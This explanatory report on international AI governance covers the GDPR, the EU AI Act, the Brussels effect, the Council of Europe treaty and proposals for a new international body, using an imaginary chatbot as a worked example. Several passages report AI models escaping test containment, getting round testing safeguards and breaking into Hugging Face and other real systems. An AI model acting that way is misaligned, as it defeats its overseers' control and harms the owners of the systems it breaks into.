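# International AI governance on the model of the GDPR and the EU AI Act: proposed bodies, scientific assessment and expert surveys

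## What the GDPR and the EU AI Act contain that a wider system could copy

International AI governance is the attempt by states, companies and international organisations to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence and check that everyone follows them. Many people who propose such rules look to two European Union laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with information about people. The EU AI Act of 2024 governs AI systems and their underlying models, with duties that increase with the risk.

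Admirers of the two laws disagree about how the rules should spread. Some expect companies everywhere to adapt in order to keep access to the European market (the "Brussels effect"), while others want a new international body to adopt parts of the laws. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its own push for a global agreement after the American midterm elections of November 2026 and is working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

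The EU is a reasonable source of mechanisms for an international system, because it has dealt with a smaller version of the same problem for decades. Its 27 member states keep their own regulators, which have to act consistently towards companies that are often American or Chinese. But several of the EU's mechanisms depend heavily on its Court of Justice, whose judgments bind every member state, and a world system would have no comparable court.

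### The GDPR: reach, assessment and shared enforcement

Heron is an imaginary chatbot whose maker has its headquarters, staff and servers outside the EU. The company trained Heron's underlying model itself and has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion a year. In mid-December 2026, it opens Heron to users in the EU, free of charge and in every official EU language.

Being based outside the EU does not exempt the company. Article 3 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which has applied since May 2018, covers any organisation with an establishment in the EU, wherever it processes the data. It also covers organisations outside the EU when they offer goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not anyone pays, or when they monitor people's behaviour there. A website does not count as an offer merely because Europeans can open it, but Heron's language menu shows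 that the company is offering them a service. The company must also appoint a representative in a member state whom regulators and users can contact.

Heron's maker must carry out a data protection impact assessment before the launch. Article 35 requires one whenever processing, especially with new technology, is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Three cases always qualify: systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, so Heron's maker would struggle to argue that it needs no assessment. The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, analyse the risks to people, and set out measures to address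 them.

The company writes this document itself and need not publish it, but a regulator can demand to see it. If the company finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before it starts, and the regulator has eight weeks to answer, or fourteen in complex cases. Much of the duty's force comes from the written record, because a company that later causes harm would find it hard to explain why it went ahead despite a risk it had foreseen, or why it has no document at all.

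Which regulator may make these demands depends on where the company makes its decisions. Under Article 56, a company whose main European office decides how to use personal data deals with one lead authority, in the country where that office is. Heron's maker has no such office, so it has no lead authority, and the data protection authority of any member state where Heron has users may demand documents, open an investigation or order the maker to stop processing data. In March 2023, when OpenAI also had no such office, the Italian authority ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. Foreign companies therefore have good reason to open a decision-making office in the EU, for example in Dublin.

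If Heron's maker does so, the Irish authority leads the case and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object (Article 60). If the Irish authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, made up of the heads of the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor. Under Article 65 the Board has one month, or two in complex cases, to decide by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, with the chair breaking any tie. The Board's decision binds the Irish authority, which then has a month to issue its final decision.

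This procedure changed the outcome of a 2023 case against Meta. The Irish authority proposed to order the company to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but not to fine it. Other authorities objected, the Board sided with them, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

Adequacy decisions deal with data that one organisation sends to another outside the EU. They matter much more when a Spanish bank wants to send its customers' files to Heron's servers than when a user types straight into Heron. Under Article 45 of the GDPR, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can find that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there without further permission. The Commission examines the country's rule of law, the state's access to data, the regulator's independence and the remedies for individuals. It must review each finding at least every four years. The Court of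 Justice requires protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and on that test it struck down two successive arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. Without an adequacy decision for Heron's home country, the bank and Heron's maker can still rely on standard contract clauses, but these involve more paperwork and give less certainty.

Article 45 of the GDPR interests designers of international systems because it lets the Commission judge a country's law and supervision once, as a whole, instead of judging each company. Jurisdictional certification, under which an international body would certify that a state's AI regulation meets a common standard, rests on the same idea. The weakness of this approach is that one party both writes the standard and decides who meets it.

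Fines under Article 83 have two ceilings. For organisational failures, such as a missing impact assessment, an authority can impose up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles, people's rights or the transfer rules, the ceiling is €20 million or 4 per cent, whichever is higher. Heron's maker could therefore face a fine of up to €40 million or €80 million, depending on the breach. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a company can't reduce the fine by booking little revenue in Europe. But the GDPR gives authorities no power to seize assets abroad, so fines are harder to collect from a firm with no European assets.

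### The EU AI Act: duties that grow with the risk

EU law has long required the makers of lifts and toys to show that their goods are safe before selling them. The AI Act applies that method to software. The Act's territorial reach is at least as wide as the GDPR's. Article 2, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a provider anywhere in the world that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) when someone uses the system's output in the EU.

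Two of the Act's exclusions matter for anyone copying it. The Act does not cover AI made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. A foreign laboratory that trains a dangerous model, keeps it in-house and never lets its output into the EU has no obligations under the Act.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level covers high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and identifying people by their faces. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product regulated under the EU laws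 listed in Annex I, such as a surgical robot. Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties. Chatbot makers must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine, and makers of systems that generate text, images or sound must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Most AI falls into the fourth level, which carries none of these duties.

Which parts of the EU AI Act apply in December 2026 depends on the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026, when enforcement of all these rules began, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material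 or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. A grace period for marking the output of older generative systems ended the same day.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervisory authorities. This should worry anyone who wants to do the same on a larger scale, because the EU did not have the standards ready in time even with a legislature, a budget and long-established standards organisations.

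Heron launches under the rules already in force. If it can produce images, the ninth ban can apply to it even though nobody designed it for pornography. The ban also covers any system whose design makes such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lacks reasonable safeguards against them, so Heron's maker needs those safeguards in place at launch.

### Assessing a high-risk system

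Suppose that in spring 2028 Heron's maker starts to sell a version that judges loan applicants. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under Annex III, so the maker must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For a credit system, the maker does this assessment itself. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and kettles, and registers the system in an EU database. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require an outside examiner, called a "notified body". A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

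The AI Act has no counterpart to the GDPR's adequacy decision. The closest provision is Article 39, which lets testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU do the work of notified bodies, but does not recognise that country's own rules.

If the maker had put the same version on sale before 2 December 2027, none of these high-risk duties would apply until the maker significantly changed the design. Chatbots change often, so the exemption might not last, but it gives makers a reason to launch early.

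The Spanish bank that buys the system must write its own assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups of people it will affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. From 2 December 2027 the bank must use an official template for this. Uuk notes that the Commission is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027.

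The bank must also carry out a GDPR assessment for the same purchase, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. The Omnibus lets it reuse the parts that overlap. The overlap is only partial because a data protection assessment starts from the processing of personal data, while an Article 27 assessment starts from the people the system affects. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can also demand that the bank explain the system's role in the decision.

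### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

As a general chatbot, Heron is not a high-risk system, but other rules cover the model behind it. Article 53 requires the maker of any general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation ready for the regulator, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A maker outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it. These rules apply to Heron from the day it launches.

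Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their abilities match those of the most advanced models and that their failures could spread across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its size, training data and number of users.

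Heron's model took 3 × 10^25 operations. Its maker had to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it would. The maker may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, Article 55 requires the maker to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft.

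The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to its ability, and better training methods get more out of the same computation every year. The count is still very useful because a company can calculate it before the model exists, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. Since the measure is rough, it is appropriate that the law treats it as a presumption, which puts the burden of argument on the maker, and that the Commission can change the figure without a new act of parliament.

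### Who may demand what

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, so the same institution handles political leadership and technical supervision. The Omnibus extended the Office's exclusive power to AI systems whose maker also built the model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. Heron therefore has a single AI regulator, in Brussels, but its maker may face data protection authorities all over Europe. The Spanish bank, which is only a user, stays under Spanish supervision.

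From the day of launch, the AI Office can demand documents and information from Heron's maker (Article 91). If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself (Article 92), and it can then require the maker to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Users can complain, and a national authority that suspects a breach by the chatbot can refer the case to the Office, which must say within four months whether it will act. The Office can also carry out inspections, but its officials may enter only premises "located in the Union". Heron's maker has none, so the Office must rely on remote inspection, orders to open up the system, and the threat of shutting the maker out of the EU market.

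The Future Society and other civil society groups argued in an open letter of November 2026, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. That seems right, and an international body with fewer staff than the Office and no power to shut companies out of a market would find such claims even harder to check.

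Two of the three bodies around the AI Office mainly discuss and advise. The AI Board has one representative per member state and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. It has no equivalent of Article 65 of the GDPR and cannot overrule anyone. The advisory forum includes companies, civil society and academics. On 16 November 2026 its members elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests.

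The scientific panel is the more original invention. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for independent experts to support enforcement, and the Commission appointed 60 on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. At least 80 per cent must come from the EU, the European Free Trade Association or the European Economic Area. Ten of the experts on the Commission's published list come from elsewhere, including the United States, China and Canada. All members serve in a personal capacity, publicly declare their interests and take no instructions.

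The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert. By a simple majority, the panel can warn the AI Office that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been treated as a systemic-risk model. The alert must name a contact at the company and give facts and reasons. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. But under *Article 90* the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert and does not have to, and the AI Office can turn down a request for information.

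In its first months the panel mostly gave advice. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which AI companies had lost control of models, the growing difficulty of monitoring models, and the prospect of AI that improves itself. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. Four months after the panel was appointed, outside scientists were helping a regulator decide what to ask two leading American laboratories.

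### Fines and the review clause

The AI Act's fines follow the GDPR's pattern but have a higher maximum. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving false information to an authority (Article 99). The higher of the two figures applies, except for smaller firms. Article 101 caps fines for makers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent or €15 million. Heron's maker could therefore be fined up to €140 million if the chatbot breaks a ban and €60 million if the company breaches its duties as the model's maker. The Omnibus added daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for companies that ignore certain orders about their AI systems. For Heron's maker, that would be up to about €270,000 a day.

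*Article 112* of the Act also sets a timetable for reviewing it. Every year the European Commission must consider whether to change the lists of bans and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028 it must judge whether the AI Office has enough power and staff. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole Act and on whether the EU needs a separate agency. An assessment of enforcement, due by 2 August 2031, must consider the need for an agency again. The AI Office must also develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating levels of risk, which could include structured expert judgement.

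These reviews happen on fixed dates. The Commission does not have to hold one early if training becomes cheaper or models suddenly become more capable. It can move faster under political pressure. The ban on sexual deepfakes, for example, became law less than two years after the Act entered into force.

### Parts that could be copied

| Part | Where it stands | What a wider system would have to supply |
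|---|---|---|
| Reach beyond borders | GDPR Art. 3; AI Act Art. 2 | A market that companies will not give up |
| Assessment before use | GDPR Art. 35; AI Act Arts. 27, 43, 55 | Reviewers with the right and the skill to check what companies write about themselves |
| Coordination among authorities | GDPR Arts. 56, 60, 65; AI Act Arts. 65, 75 | Votes that bind the outvoted state, and a court behind them |
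| Expert alerts | AI Act Arts. 68, 90 | Access to company information, and a duty to answer the alert, which the EU lacks |
| Recognition of other countries' rules | GDPR Art. 45; for testing bodies only, AI Act Art. 39 | A shared standard, and a judge who is not one of the parties |
| Fines | GDPR Art. 83; AI Act Arts. 99, 101 | States willing to collect from their own companies |

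## The case for spreading European rules through market access

Negotiating an international organisation takes years, and any state can refuse to join. Some supporters of European regulation think the EU can spread its rules without one. Companies want to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants, so they follow its rules, and many then find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this process in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which argued that the EU was shaping global commerce without seeking other nations' cooperation or using international institutions.

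Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be large enough that companies would rather adapt than leave. The state must have regulators able to enforce its rules, and politicians who want strict ones. An article in the Revue Européenne du Droit contrasts the EU on this last point with the United States, which has the market but lacks the political will. The rules must also target something that can't easily move away. Capital can move to a country with looser rules, but European consumers stay where they are, so anyone who wants to sell to them has to accept European rules. Finally, it must be hard or expensive to treat Europe separately. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* calls this condition "non-divisibility" and says that a company applies the EU standard everywhere when a separate European supply would cost too much.

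The Brussels effect takes two forms. The de facto effect occurs when companies apply EU rules where no law requires it. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* gives the example of cookie consent banners, which many websites show to all visitors, wherever they live, because one process is simpler than two. The de jure effect occurs when other countries pass laws in line with the EU's, partly because multinational companies lobby against conflicting rules. This form lasts longer because a local regulator enforces the law, whereas a company can drop a voluntary practice at any time.

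### A forecast for AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the argument to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. In their analysis, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU market, and then whether to sell the European version of its product elsewhere as well.

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary chatbot, earns its maker €100 million a year in Europe after other costs, and that complying with EU rules costs €30 million. The maker stays in Europe, but must decide whether to offer the same version everywhere. Maintaining a separate version for the rest of the world would cost €20 million a year. If using the European safeguards elsewhere would lose the maker only €5 million, it keeps a single version, and users in Nairobi get those safeguards too. If using them elsewhere would lose it €50 million, the maker builds two versions.

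Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest de facto effect where a company must build compliance into a product early. They expected this for medical devices, software for managing workers, some biometric systems and legal technology, and for requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. They thought the effect was less likely for credit scoring, because lenders mostly buy systems for one region. They expected notices telling people that they are talking to a machine to spread only weakly, since a company can show them in Europe and hide them elsewhere, and they expected bans to hardly spread at all. The effect might extend to "foundation models", the general-purpose models on which others build products, if their makers wanted every product built on them to meet EU requirements by default.

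Siegmann and Anderljung described four channels for the de jure effect. Governments may copy a law because they expect it to work. The EU may promote its rules in international bodies, such as the standards organisation ISO. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, so that local rivals face the same costs. And the EU may reward countries that adopt similar law, for instance with easier trade. They considered this last channel implausible for AI, because the proposed Act had no clause recognising equivalent foreign rules. They expected China to borrow more from EU law than the US federal government would.

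### What the GDPR achieved

The forecast used the GDPR as a precedent, and the GDPR did change what companies do outside Europe, though unevenly. In May 2018 Microsoft extended the law's main user rights to its customers worldwide. But Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, so the GDPR no longer covered them. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that language model developers still use GDPR terms in their privacy policies.

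By early 2025 about 170 countries had data privacy laws. Many of these laws are older than the GDPR and others borrow only parts of it, so the number overstates the EU's influence. Clearer cases of that influence include Brazil's 2018 law and California's privacy legislation. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that China's 2021 law gives citizens GDPR-like protection against companies but none against the state. If a world body tried to restrain governments' own use of AI, countries would probably copy its rules just as selectively.

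Adequacy decisions gave other countries a reason to move closer to European law. At the end of 2025, fifteen countries and territories held one: Andorra, Argentina, Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Israel, Japan, Jersey, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. Canada's covers only commercial organisations, and the American one covers only companies that join the Data Privacy Framework, which the EU adopted in July 2023 after its Court of Justice had struck down two predecessors. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026), a German court recently had to explain why the United States still counts as a democracy before it could uphold a transfer of data there. The EU can set high conditions for a small trading partner, but it has found them much harder to maintain against the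 United States, which hosts most of its cloud services.

GDPR fines have been large by the standards of privacy law. The three largest by the end of 2025 were the €1.2 billion fine against Meta, Luxembourg's €746 million fine against Amazon in 2021, and Ireland's €530 million fine against TikTok in 2025 for sending Europeans' data to China.

Studies of the GDPR have found that it did some economic harm. The economists Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel estimated in 2022 that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps were presumably worth removing, but the fall in new apps suggests that the law also kept out useful products. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors just after the law took effect. Small vendors lost the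 most business and Google gained share, so the market became more concentrated. Strict AI rules could have a similar effect, since a company like Google can spread the cost of compliance over far more users than a start-up can.

Cross-border enforcement of the GDPR has been slow. A French digital rights group complained about LinkedIn in May 2018, within days of the GDPR taking effect, and the Irish authority issued its decision and a €310 million fine in October 2024. The EU has since passed a regulation on procedure, which will apply from April 2027. It gives the lead authority 15 months for a normal investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases, and sets common rules on complaints and on the right to be heard. Even under the 27-month limit, a leading AI developer may replace its best model several times before the authority decides whether the first one broke the law.

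### How companies have responded to the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident in the part of their forecast about high-risk systems. Nobody can test that part yet because the EU has postponed the duties for those systems. The evidence so far comes mostly from the makers of general-purpose models.

Their main instrument is a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticised the rest of the code for "overreach". Meta refused to sign. According to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs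 EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Signing the code shows only that a company wants to sell in Europe. For a Brussels effect, the code must also change what the company does elsewhere, and the safety chapter could well do this. Companies usually train one model for the whole world, so testing it for dangerous abilities or protecting it better against theft benefits users outside Europe too. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the code existed. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI described in July 2026 how its safety work matched the code. Some of that work would have happened anyway. The code may still make it harder for a company to drop such practices later.

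Supporters' best statistic comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47 per cent of the firms citing the Act in their governance disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. This is a small group, because only 13 per cent of the companies had any formal AI governance framework and 53 per cent of those cited the Act. That makes about 205 firms, of which roughly 96, or 3 per cent of the sample, are based outside the EU. Many of the 96 probably sell in Europe and have to comply there anyway. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, lists such direct legal reach separately from other kinds of Brussels effect. Compliance of this kind does not show that European rules have spread beyond the companies they legally bind.

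Despite the headline figure, the foundation describes the effect as "not yet broad-based" and concentrated where companies have the strongest market incentives. Of the firms based outside the EU that cite the Act, 35 per cent are American, and about one in five American IT companies in the sample mentions it. Firms from outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU firms on matters such as board oversight. But only 12.4 per cent of all the companies require a human to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it.

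Smaller developers barely mention the Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, up to the start of September 2026. They found just over 1,500 genuine references to the Act in more than four million documentation pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. Most stated who was responsible for compliance, often the user, but said little about how to comply. The search covered only explicit mentions in English, and a developer can document a model properly without naming the law. Free open models without systemic risk also have lighter duties. Still, the search period ended a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model makers, when one would expect worried developers to ask questions.

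Companies have also responded by keeping products out of Europe, as the theory allows. Euronews (2026) reports that they most often blame the EU's competition rules for large platforms, the AI Act and data protection law. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British AI governance research centre GovAI, checked such explanations against 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta's rate in the EU was about 26 per cent. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across both markets mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, which limits training with personal data.

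GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, although its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for models. Delays had become rarer, with none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. Europeans rarely missed much, and the longest they waited for the top-ranked model of the time was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. So far, the big American developers have nearly always chosen to stay in the European market.

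### Which countries have copied the AI Act

Foreign governments have shown less interest. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic think tank CEPA, found few imitators of the EU AI Act. Norway is adopting the Act itself, as expected given its close ties to the EU's single market. Peru has two AI laws that resemble the European model, but analysts doubt that it can enforce them. In Brazil, industry pressure weakened a bill with European-style risk levels before it passed the Senate in late 2024 and went to the lower house. Canada's similar bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Chile's government proposed a law in 2024 with four risk levels much like the EU's. Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed laws in late 2025 that also sort AI systems by risk.

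Much of the EU's approach can be lost when other countries copy it. South Korea's AI Basic Act of December 2024 borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency, but CEPA notes that it requires no outside audit before launch and caps fines at 30 million won, about €20,000. In the EU, Heron's maker could be fined up to €140 million. Japan, Singapore, the UK, Australia and New Zealand have preferred guidance or existing laws, and Switzerland plans limited changes to its existing laws. The United States still has no general federal AI law. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, partly overlaps with the EU code's safety chapter, including on published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it is hard to say how much of this California took from Europe.

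Jianyun Huang, an international law scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, concluded in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized* (2026) that the AI Act's hoped-for influence abroad "has yet to materialize", unlike that of the GDPR. This seems right about the Act's influence on legislation, but it is too early to judge its influence on companies, because the largest group of duties does not yet apply and enforcement against model makers began only four months ago.

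The difference from the GDPR probably has more to do with incentives than with timing. A country that brings its privacy law close to the EU's can win an adequacy decision, but copying the AI Act brings no comparable benefit, since the country's companies must still meet EU requirements one product at a time. CEPA observes that almost all governments want to protect privacy, but that many expect more benefits than risks from AI and fear that the Act's costs would fall on their own start-ups.

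The EU has also weakened its own example. eTrade for all argues that the 16-month delay to the high-risk rules exposes a gap between the EU's ambitions and its ability to achieve them, which should worry any country using the Act as a template. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in European digital rules, although public sources do not show how far this pressure caused the delay. In Bradford's theory, the EU's influence depends on its political will, and a powerful enough trading partner can weaken that will directly.

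### The treaty route

European principles can also spread by treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. Parties must ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess and reduce risks, give people ways to challenge harmful uses, and set up independent oversight. They report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems but cannot impose fines or inspect laboratories.

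The treaty's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will meet its obligations mainly through the AI Act, so the convention adds little to what EU law already requires. The treaty does not cover national defence, states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and most research and development is exempt.

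The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China has not signed. Signing commits a state to very little until it ratifies, and by late October only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect roughly three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts only towards the five, and none of its members has signed separately, so the missing ratifications must come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the UK.

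### Models and laboratories outside the market

Both routes leave gaps where the risks may be greatest. The AI Act does not cover a foreign model whose output never enters the EU. A company might use such a model to speed up its own research, or sell it only to its home government. Some of the most capable models already reach only selected customers. GovAI lists three such models from 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and notes that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw that version of Mythos, along with the widely available Fable. In that case the US government decided what Europeans could use, and the EU's threat to close its market was irrelevant.

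The threat is also weak against a developer that gives its model away. A Chinese company that publishes a model for anyone to download may have little European revenue to lose. Once copies are on thousands of computers, an order to withdraw the model cannot remove them.

Even a company that sells widely in Europe can leave regulators uninformed about what happens in its laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first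 requests for information*. The office can fine a company for a false answer, but it needs outside evidence to detect one, and its inspectors have no right to enter a laboratory in California.

The EU no longer relies on its market alone. Finland and Norway are leading a push for a new international organisation that would monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* reports that 20 more countries have signed up to the idea and that the EU supports it (Uuk, 2026).

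## The case for a new international body and what it would do

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories cite recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain scientific expertise. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable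 verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed.

Leaders from 20 countries signed at the launch, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. A day later, Stanciuc reported 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 on 25 September, after France had joined. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Italy and Poland had still not signed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, does want to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency, and in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) the two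 governments agreed to explore working more closely on international AI governance.

Signing the Call creates no legal duty, and its request for an institution leaves most of the design open. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model triggers a duty or a meeting. States might agree to meet as soon as a model can break into a hospital network without human help. Unlike the EU's count of training operations, an ability can be measured only by testing, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. States must therefore first agree on which test counts, who runs it and what score is too high. The phrase "enable verification" is just as vague. It could mean that the institution has its own inspectors, or only that national regulators share a method.

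Some of the same governments took a smaller step in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for sharing the results. National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance with them. Verification is among the agreed priorities in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) but not in the Canadian text. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The objection is fair, but any later institution would need common tests, and the declaration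 might produce some.

One argument for a new international body is that harm from AI crosses borders. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that people anywhere can use a model trained in one country, and that a pathogen designed with AI could kill people far from its designers. Competition also pushes companies and governments to take risks that they might avoid if their rivals faced the same limits. Huang's Völkerrechtsblog essay adds that developers can move to whichever country regulates least.

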